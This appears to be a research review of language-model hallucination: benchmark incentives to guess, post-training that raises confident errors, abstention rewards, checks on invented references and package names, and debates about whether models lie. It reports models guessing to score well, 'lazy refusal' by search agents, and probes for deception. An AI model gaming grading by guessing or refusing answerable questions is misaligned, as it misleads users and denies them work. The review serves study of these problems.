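| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a note telling the models to guess, o4-mini appears to know more than GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini moves slightly ahead once the note is added, so the earlier difference came from o4-mini's greater readiness to guess. GPT-5-mini answered about 62% more of the questions when told to guess, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right, so it had usually been right to abstain.

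Stating a penalty for wrong answers also helps, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would earn for abstaining, which is equivalent to stating the t/(1 − t) penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations still rests on an argument about incentives. The argument is good, since developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under different grading schemes and comparing the results.

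### More confident errors after post-training

Post-training can also make a model more certain of its mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 trivia questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The chat versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

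That comparison sounds worse than it is, because the base models were rarely confident about anything. A fairer measure is the share of confident answers that were wrong. In the main results, that share rose from about 3–4% in the base models to between 10% and 26% in the chat versions, which is still a large increase. The paper's tables are inconsistent about the exact counts, and even about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so only the direction and rough size of this change are safe to use.

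Confident errors were concentrated on less-viewed entities (between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month) and were less of a problem for the most popular ones. The base models tended to give low probabilities to their wrong answers about unfamiliar entities, whereas the chat versions often gave probabilities close to 1.

Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, makes it possible to follow the change through post-training, because its developers published a version from each stage:

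| After training on | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (base model) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Example conversations | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preferences between answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Every stage made the model more confident, and made that confidence less reliable.

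Huang and colleagues told the chat models to reply with only the name of an entity, which discourages them from declining to answer. The experiment therefore measures how sure a model is when it has to answer, not how often users see confident errors. When the chat models received only the bare question, they still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models, so the instruction is not the whole cause.

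The researchers blame the training loss in a common method of preference training. It keeps falling as the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers widens, however wide the gap already is. Training can therefore push the model towards certainty even when it has learned nothing about the entity. The researchers tried capping the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. The cap mostly prevented the damage from training for too long. After eight passes through the data, the capped version of Mistral 7B made 35% fewer confident errors than the uncapped one, but after a single pass it made only 2.4% fewer.

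### Training a model to abstain

Developers can instead reward abstention directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward and varies its size with the stakes. It suggests a penalty of 1 point for homework help and 100 points for medical diagnosis, where answering would score better on average than abstaining only if the model were about 99% likely to be right.

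A common training method has the model reply to the same question several times, then makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. For example, a model might give six wrong answers to a question about an obscure festival and abstain twice. If all eight replies score −1, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. *TruthRL* (2025) describes this problem and scores abstentions 0 instead. The average is then −0.75, so the abstentions score above it and become more likely.

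The same reward can discourage needless abstention. If four answers are right and score 1 each, two are wrong and score −1, and two are abstentions and score 0, the average is 0.25, so the abstentions score below average. *TruthRL* reports that abstention rose during training on one group of questions and fell on another. A developer would want this if the first group contained the questions the model couldn't answer.

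Balancing accuracy against hallucination is hard in practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off, so a developer still has to choose how much accuracy to give up for fewer hallucinations. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed three-way rewards balance the two poorly, and instead bases its reward on an estimate of what the model knows.

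Models that search the web have a further reason to abstain too much, because refusing takes far less work than a search with many steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". It proposes rewarding refusal less on questions that the model can probably answer, and lowering the reward further whenever the model refuses too often overall. Obscure real names seem especially vulnerable, because a model that stops searching early for a real village festival seldom finds the right answer, which leaves training few successes to reinforce.

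Kalai and colleagues measured what abstention can cost in right answers, though without any training. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers here follow from the published scores and are accurate to about a point:

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
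| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. Both trades are worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. But all four models appear to get worse on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

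Simply telling a model to express uncertainty can be a much worse tradeoff. When Huang and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, it removed only 5.6% of the confident errors and preserved only 65% of the right answers.

A model can also give its best answer along with a confidence, which avoids refusing questions about real things. Damani and colleagues (2025) train for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right and it states a confidence q, the expected reward is

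p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers it. The expected reward is then p², which is larger for likelier answers, so the model also has a reason to give the answer it finds most probable. But the invented name still reaches the user. Kalai and colleagues note that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be better to withhold the name.

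## Checking names a model has produced

When a model has listed ten papers and someone has to decide which of them exist, it is best to search for each title. For so few titles, searching is about as quick as asking the model and gives much better evidence. Asking a model makes more sense when there are thousands of names to check, or when a developer wants to catch an invented name before a user sees it.

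These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Check | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model whether the thing exists | The model treats the name as familiar, or only as plausible | The name is fake, or real but obscure |
| Ask the same model for a detail several times | The model has probably learned about the thing, or about something with a similar name | The name is fake, or the model can't recall the detail |
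| Ask a different model | Little, because models share many inventions | Little, if the name is obscure |
| Search the web for the exact name | Somebody has put those words online | The name is probably fake, if such things usually leave a trace online |
| Look in a catalogue or register | Something with that name exists | The name is fake if the list is complete, and unresolved if it isn't |
| Open the work or product itself | The thing exists, and you can see whether it fits the model's description | Little, if the thing is just hard to obtain |

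### Questions to the same model

In the best-known experiment on this, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 2, all now long out of date. They asked each model for five existing works on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the middle-sized Llama 76.7%.

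Agrawal and colleagues then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. One was to ask directly whether the work existed. The model answered ten times with random variation, and the title's score was the share of answers that contained "yes". They tried three wordings of the question, and in two of them they mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the title.

The indirect test was to ask the model who wrote the work, three times in separate conversations. The model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the average was the title's score. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw. A model can easily say "yes" ten times about a fake, but it is less likely to invent the same four authors three times.

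The two methods worked about equally well for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the plainest direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model, but no method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llamas.

### A fake with three sets of authors

One of the invented titles was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered "yes" when asked whether this paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model gave these answers in different conversations:

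- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears in more than one list, so the overlap is 0% for each of the three pairs of lists, and the average is also 0%. Any one of these answers would have looked convincing on its own, because each list is a real team that has published together in this field. Rao and Yehudayoff wrote the textbook *Communication Complexity and Applications*, which is probably where most of the fake title came from. If two of the three answers had named them, one pair of lists would have matched and the average would have been 33%.

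The check can therefore fail when a fake title closely resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When asked three times who wrote it, the model always named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

Real titles fail more often than fakes pass. Agrawal and colleagues published the indirect scores for random samples of 30 real and 30 invented titles from two of the models. If a title needs a score above 50% to pass, the results are:

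| Model | Real titles that pass | Invented titles that pass |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

About 53% of GPT-4's titles were real. Keeping only the titles that pass the check would raise that share to about 92%, but would also discard three in ten of the real ones. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

The questions weren't always cheaper than a search, either. Running all of them cost about 7 cents per title for GPT-4 and half a cent for ChatGPT, while a Bing search cost 2.5 cents.

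### Obscure papers and repeated titles

Newer models still can't say who wrote most papers. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. They combined the true authors and the model's answer into one list and measured the share of names that were wrong or missing from the answer. This error rate was over 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. A model that has to invent authors will probably name different people each time, so the indirect check would reject nearly all the rarely cited papers, even though they are real.

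Models are no more reliable on other details. In *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall (2026) asked GPT-4o mini four questions about each of 64,055 articles from 2021, and most of the answers were wrong. The larger GPT-4.1 named the right journal for only a small majority of that year's most cited articles.

This matters less for references a model writes from memory, because the real ones tend to be famous. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models. Among those it could confirm, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,133 across models. In the collection of 1.9 million papers that Zhong and colleagues drew on, only about 1.5% had more than 256 citations. The indirect check is therefore reasonable for references written from memory, but poor for a bibliography that a person compiled or a model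 found by searching the web.

Naser's results also support a simpler consistency check. He gave each model the same request three times, and 88.9% of the works that came up at least twice were real. Like the question about authors, this check probably favours famous works, since a model is more likely to repeat those.

### Asking a second model

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that models agree surprisingly often about things that don't exist, so a second model may not be an independent check on a name. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects and mark one of the four options in each as correct. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction". All 13 models then answered the questions without any hint that the concepts were fictional.

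When the models gave an answer, they matched the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In another version, the question writer first wrote a paragraph about the concept. Agreement then rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the agreement, since Google searches for over 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. Clues in the options explain some of it. For instance, in the version with a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and matched 35% of the marked answers in the first version and 55% in the second. The models did much better, so they probably also extend what they have learned in similar ways.

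If a second model gives the same details about a festival as the first, it may only have made the same guess. It is better to ask the second model directly whether the festival exists. The models in the experiment recognised fiction better when asked outright whether a paragraph described a real concept, though they still missed some fictional ones.

Different models also invent some of the same names. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models and found 2,282 different package names that did not exist. Each of the five models invented the same 104 of these names. Those 104 account for about 42% of all mentions of invented packages, so the most common fakes are also the ones another model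 is most likely to suggest.

Agreement between models is better evidence for academic references than for package names. In Naser's data, 95.6% of the works cited by at least three of the ten models were real. Three models seldom invent the same paper title because so many titles are possible, whereas package names are short and follow conventions. Agreement is also better evidence when each model produces the title independently than when it is shown the title and asked to confirm it.

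### Confidence in recommended products

A developer might hope to remove inventions by asking the model how confident it is in each name and dropping the least confident ones. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested this on recommendations. He showed four models the recent choices of about 300 users in each of three catalogues, and had them recommend ten more items to each user, with a confidence from 0 to 100. This is the share of recommended items that were missing from the catalogue:

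| Model | Films (MovieLens) | Local businesses (Yelp) | Toys (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

The models' confidence barely reflected these differences. Across the 12 combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

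The same thing happened within the toy catalogue. When a user's next choice was a popular toy, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% when it was an obscure one. Mistral's average confidence was about the same for both groups of users.

Filtering by confidence was therefore almost useless. Ravikumar tried cutoffs designed to keep between 80% and 95% of the items that were in the catalogue. At best, this lowered the share of items missing from the catalogue by 1.65 percentage points. The median reduction was 0.02 points, and in 18 of 48 cases the share rose.

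Two things limit what this shows. A toy that is missing from Amazon's 2023 data may still exist. Also, as Ravikumar suggests, the models may have rated how well an item suited the user when asked for their confidence. When he changed the prompt to focus on the catalogue, the share of Llama's recommended businesses that were missing fell from 12.9% to 1.5%, a much larger improvement than any filter achieved. But the new prompt also changed what the model recommended, so it didn't just make the confidence more accurate. With the new prompt, Claude became less confident even though more of its recommendations were in the catalogue.

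### Looking the name up

Searching for an exact title works well for papers and books because their titles are usually long and specific. Most of the errors come from short or general titles. A Bing search counted ChatGPT's "Linear logic and its applications" as real because those words occur in the longer title "Temporal Linear Logic and Its Applications". Adding the author's name doesn't always help. When Zhong and colleagues searched for "Is this tragic or comic" together with "H. White", Google reported 49.3 million results for a paper with no citations. The number of results means little, so the check requires opening a result to see what it is.

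Exact searches also miss real things that a model has named slightly differently. In Ravikumar's study, exact matching found only 49.6% of the items that a person had confirmed were in the catalogue. For example, a model may write "Se7en" where the catalogue has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". Looser matching can wrongly accept items that are not in the catalogue. On a sample of toys, a common method accepted 27 of 41 such items because it ignores extra words.

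For academic work, a program can query catalogues such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Naser searched all three and gave each possible match up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A reference needed 80 points to be confirmed, so one with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors could still pass. The method also rejected some real works. Another model searched the web for 75 of the rejected references and found eight.

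A work's absence from an incomplete catalogue doesn't prove that it is fake. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) looked up 17,443 references from four models in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and between 36% and 61% remained unresolved. A closer look at 100 references indicated that many of the unresolved ones were fake, but a program that rejects every unresolved reference will also reject real work. *CiteAudit* (2026) recommends searching the wider web to fill some of the gaps.

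Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's page. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI wrong most often. A DOI that doesn't work is therefore weak evidence that the paper is fake, and one that works may lead to a different paper. Searching for the title first and then comparing the other details works better. The invented references found in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, all had errors in several details, so a single wrong digit is more likely to be a mistake in a real reference.

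### What web search fixes

Giving the model web search doesn't guarantee real references. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid reference rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, with no consistent improvement from online search. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) notes that legal research tools that retrieve documents still invent court cases, even though their makers advertise them as free of hallucinations. Search helps only if the model, or a program that checks its answer, looks up each name and drops those it can't find.

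Search is weakest for things that few people write about online. A village festival may appear only on posters and in a local newspaper that nobody has digitised. The evidence may also be in another language, as it was for nearly all of Chen and colleagues' non-English questions about local culture. An empty English search for a Thai custom is therefore weak evidence that the custom is fake, and the checker should also search for the Thai name in Thai script.

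Conversely, a fake can already be online. A search for the invented novel *Tidewater Dreams* now finds plenty of pages, many of them news reports about the mistake. Fake references are harder to notice when they appear in the bibliographies of published papers. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented paper can have its own entry. The checker should look for a publisher's page, a library record or a copy of the work itself, and give little weight to a mention in another list.

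### Invented references in published papers

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of checking tools, compares two large studies of invented references in published research. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

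The other study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in four collections of papers in 2025. That is far more than Topaz and colleagues found in three years, even though both studies covered about 2.5 million papers. The studies looked at different kinds of papers, and an estimated total can include fakes that nobody has identified individually. The rise since 2023 is better established than either total.

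Researchers who study language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025.

Because fakes are still rare in published papers, most references that an automatic check flags will be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references. After checking them by hand, the researchers classified only 30 (about 6%) as invented. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the others may also be fake. Even so, an editor who rejected papers based on the first list would have accused many honest authors. At SIGCSE, the largest conference in the study, the number of confirmed fakes rose from three in 2025 to 17 in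 2026.

When there are too many references to look up at once, a program can use their wording alone to decide which to check first. Naser trained a simple classifier on features of the reference text, and it separated invented references from real ones with an AUROC of 0.834 on output from models not included in its training data. That is good enough for deciding what to check first, but not for rejecting a reference.

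### Packages that come to exist

Package names are easy to check, because a registry either has the name or doesn't. Invented ones also carry an unusual risk, since anyone can register the name and publish malicious code under it. A programmer who then follows the model's suggestion will install that code.

The five models Churilov tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. He took his prompts from an earlier test of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. *PackMonitor* (2026) puts the overall rate in that test at 19.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model Churilov tested, did about as well as the others at 4.8%. But his best model only matched the best commercial model in the earlier test, at about 3.6%.

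Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates of invented names about a quarter higher, because they relied on an old list of packages. Some of the names they counted as invented were real packages missing from the list. Others came from correct instructions to load a package whose name in code differs from its name in the registry. For the current version, he queried the live registries in two ways, repeated the queries at least 12 hours later, and counted a name as absent only if every query agreed. He also checked when each existing package first appeared, because a model had still invented a name if somebody registered it only afterwards.

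Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

A package name can exist and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of the 823 packages they suggested. About half of the flagged names did not exist on PyPI, and the rest did but had descriptions that a classifier marked as suspicious. One of these was "skimage", where the programmer almost certainly wants "scikit-image". The classifier can also be wrong, as it flagged "taskgraph", a package from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a programmer should check that it exists, who publishes it and how old it is.

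### An encyclopedia written from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) is probably the largest collection of names from a model's memory. GPT-5 mini, without web search, wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then one about each suitable subject it had linked to, and continued this way until there were about a million articles. This is close to the title game in reverse, with the model choosing all the titles.

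They took a random sample of 1,000 subjects and looked for evidence on each:

| Evidence | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 567 |
| No Wikipedia article, but usable pages on selected websites | 311 |
| Neither | 122 |

At least 57% of the subjects have a Wikipedia article, and up to 88% have some outside support. The higher figure is less certain, because a search for an invented name can return a page about something similar. The 122 subjects without outside support may be fakes, or real things that the selected websites don't cover.

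Wikipedia had articles on all ten sampled subjects that were one link away from Vannevar Bush, but on only 51% of those six links away. Saeed and Razniewski argue that there is less evidence to check claims against further from Bush, and that the model doesn't make more false claims there. Their main support is that Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of the claims they checked in the random sample, while it confirmed 68.4% and didn't settle the rest.

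That figure can't show how many subjects are invented, because it covers only subjects with a Wikipedia article, which excludes nearly all the fakes. The check against other websites includes subjects without an article, but it counts a claim as false only if a source contradicts it, and sources seldom contradict claims about something that doesn't exist. Most claims in an article about an imaginary festival would be left unsettled, as would most claims in an accurate article about an obscure real one. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) acknowledge that such claims could be either rare knowledge or plausible hallucination, and warn that a page is no evidence that its subject exists.

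They also had DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedias from the same starting point. Across the first 120,000 articles from each of the three models, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. Wikipedia had articles on 94% of a sample of those shared subjects, compared with 71–72% in samples from each model's own list. As with academic references, a name that several models produce independently is more likely to be real, but this helps with only a small share of the names.

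## What a correct verdict shows about knowledge

A model that classifies Marie Curie as real and the Dornwick Plateau as fake is right both times, but there are at least four possible explanations for its answers. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model will handle other names, so experiments can partly settle which is correct.

### Four explanations

The most modest explanation for a correct verdict is familiarity. A model may judge a name to be real only because it has processed that name before, much as people often recognise a face without being able to place it. Familiarity is enough to do well in most title games, since real names occur in training text and most fakes don't. It also fits much of the evidence, such as models being more confident about more famous names, and Claude making up answers about names it recognises but can recall little about.

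A more generous explanation is that models know, to a limited extent, what they know. Prato and colleagues trained small models on invented diaries, and the models learned to produce the right number of entries for each diarist, which they could not have done from familiarity with the name alone. Models can also learn to verify a fact before they can produce it.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, compares models to pupils in an exam. A pupil who doesn't know who invented something in American history could always write "Thomas Edison" and would sometimes be right. Hardly any pupil would make up a whole essay with sources, because the tiny chance of success isn't worth the embarrassment. Models feel no embarrassment, and Alexander argues that training rewards guesses even when they are very unlikely to be right, so models guess even when they detect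 that the guess is poor. On this view, we need to explain why a model ever declines to answer.

The last explanation is indifference to the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it. If models produce bullshit in this sense, they output whatever sounds plausible, and the same process produces both correct and incorrect verdicts.

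### Familiar names and real things

Familiarity and existence usually go together, which is why an ordinary title game can't separate them. The useful names are the ones where they come apart:

| | Real | Not real |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Marie Curie | Sherlock Holmes |
| Unfamiliar | A village that one local newspaper mentioned once | The Dornwick Plateau |

A player who relied only on familiarity would be right about Curie and the plateau, and wrong about Holmes and the village.

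Models can also know that a famous name is fictional. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the unmodified Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, which makes the androids in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. Harry Potter must be far more familiar to the model than most real people, so the model has evidently also retained that he is a character. It would not need a general idea of existence to do this, since an association between his name and words such as "novel" would be enough. That association is still a fact about Harry Potter, and it is the relevant one for judging whether he is real.

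These figures don't show how accurate the model is, because the researchers kept only the 146 entities that their models already classed correctly. That filter removes any fictional character that a model classed as a real person. Minor characters and places would probably be harder, since a passage about an invented town in a forgotten novel can read much like a passage about a real one.

Models abstain on obscure real names in much the same way as on fakes, which better fits the familiarity explanation. Having no memory of something is good evidence against its existence only if the training text would have mentioned it if it existed. A national capital that no text mentions almost certainly doesn't exist, but an unmentioned village might, and a model that flatly calls the village fake ignores this difference.

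### A hundred statements about nowhere

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether familiar and unfamiliar inventions affect a model differently. They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after adding 100 other statements before the question. Some runs added statements from fiction, such as one that puts the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, while others added statements with newly invented names, such as one that puts the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

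The table gives the share of true statements that a model accepted at first and then stopped accepting, as a median over the models:

| Statements placed first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of ordinary statements | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with letter patterns like those of fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, only what is true within the story | 17% | 29% |

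The difference was less clear for a third set, about medical treatments.

This doesn't show that the models came to believe in Norminsk, because Dies and colleagues measured only which true statements the models gave up. A model that has just processed 100 lines of apparent nonsense may become more likely to answer "neither", which counted as giving up the statement. Separate figures for "false" and "neither" would help tell confusion from a change of belief.

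The result may depend on knowledge as well as familiarity. Neither kind of statement describes the world, and the unfamiliar kind did more damage, which is consistent with an effect of familiarity. But a model might also set the fictional statements aside more easily because it can recall that they are fiction.

Dies and colleagues also trained probes on the models' hidden states with the invented or fictional statements relabelled as true. Fewer than 8% of the true statements lost their "true" classification as a result. The relabelling changed only the probes and left the models' hidden states for the test statements the same. The low figures therefore show that true statements remain easy to separate from the rest, but they are not evidence that the models internally resist pressure that changes their answers.

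### Teaching a model that something exists

The study that measured belief in Harry Potter was mainly about changing what models believe. Training on documents that describe invented entities as real, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, raised the average probability Qwen3-14B assigned to those entities being real from 25% to 95%. The documents repeated the entities' names and stated facts about them, so the increase could reflect either familiarity or knowledge.

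The side effects are more informative. The model also became much readier to accept fictional and made-up entities that had nothing to do with the documents. The researchers could reduce this by a method they call grafting, in which they train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting change in its weights to the chat model. These are the average probabilities of "real" for entities unrelated to the documents:

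| Qwen3-14B | Real | Fictional | Made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained directly | 90% | 52% | 59% |
| Change grafted from the base model | 93% | 30% | 23% |

The figures for real entities are derived from the published gaps between the groups. Before any of this training, average belief in either the fictional or the made-up entities can't have been above about 15%. Direct training raised belief in Harry Potter from 1% to 55%, while grafting raised it to 25%. Yet belief in the taught entities was slightly higher after grafting, at 98%, so a model can learn about new entities without becoming as confused about old ones as it does under direct training.

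The researchers had selected names that the models got right, so almost any disturbance would have made the results worse. This selection can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both started from the same names.

Nothing in the documents made Harry Potter more familiar or supplied evidence that he exists. Much of the change looks like response bias, but the model's internal separation of real and made-up entities also shrank. The researchers trained probes on unrelated true and false statements, then applied them to statements that an entity exists. The probes' average for real entities fell from 76% in the unmodified model to 60% after direct training, while the average for made-up ones rose from 45% to 50%. The separation therefore shrank mostly because real entities looked less real.

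If the model represented "the Dornwick Plateau exists" as plainly false, the probe should give a figure near zero. Its 45% suggests that the model has little information either way, although nobody has shown that these probes are well calibrated for statements about existence. When asked directly, the same model rejects nearly all such names.

The researchers suspect that direct training damages what the chat model learned in post-training. If they are right, a correct "fake" verdict depends on both a lack of stored information about the name and a learned habit of answering "no" when information is lacking. That habit can weaken even if the model learns nothing new about the name.

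### Whether models register that they are guessing

Alexander supports the idea of a shameless guess by writing that researchers see models activate features related to deception when they hallucinate. This claim probably comes from *Representation Engineering*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and academic co-authors. Alexander described the paper in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he concluded that hallucinating models are lying, because an internal pattern that represents honesty weakens whenever they hallucinate.

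The method can't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers had a model do the same tasks honestly and dishonestly, and looked for the direction in which its hidden states differed. A low honesty score therefore shows only that the model's hidden state resembles that of a lying model along that direction. A guessing model's state could easily do the same, because guessing and lying both involve writing something that the model's stored information doesn't support.

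One of the paper's own examples, which Alexander quotes, supports the same conclusion. The detector gave a slight signal of dishonesty when a model truthfully reported a grade of D. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that it might have lied instead. But a model inventing a birthplace may be just as divided between two towns with no tendency to deceive, and a detector that responds to indecision would flag that too.

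More recent work gives further reason for caution. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argues that most earlier research on lying conflates hallucination with intentional deception. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies told by open models and found that the detectors worked poorly on cases unlike their training data, where they barely beat models that had only been prompted to spot lies. Hallucinations are such cases for a detector trained on deliberate lies.

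Alexander has since dropped the word "lies", reasoning that the model has no better answer to hide. His remaining, weaker claim that models register when a guess is poor has better support, including Zhang and colleagues' detector. But it may not be true of every made-up answer, since post-training can push the probability of a wrong answer close to 1.

Alexander's claim that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones also needs correcting. In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token rather than picking one word. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In his example, a sentence breaks off after "my friend Mr." If the next word is "Jones", a model that spread its probability over many surnames and gave "Jones" 0.5% has a penalty of 5.3. One that was nearly certain of "Smith" and gave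 "Jones" only 0.01% has a penalty of 9.2. Pretraining therefore does punish overconfident guessing. The shamelessness has to come from elsewhere, partly from the need to write one particular name and partly from later grading that gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Is it bullshit?

The main philosophical case that language models are indifferent to truth comes from three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, who argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Their argument works whether or not the model has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from how it was designed, which was to produce text that resembles human writing, and such text doesn't have to be true. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people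 about what one is doing, and they are less sure that ChatGPT qualifies.

They accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, and hold that a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is true, so no result in the title game could refute them. A model with 99% hits and 1% false alarms would still be a soft bullshitter if it were designed only to produce convincing text. Their claim hardly competes with the other three, because it concerns what the model is for, while the others concern how its answers depend on what it has learned.

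In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) replies that the charge has implausible implications and rests on a misunderstanding of how the models work. He gives a shorter version in a magazine article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept loses its point without one. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in any useful sense, because they can track it indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

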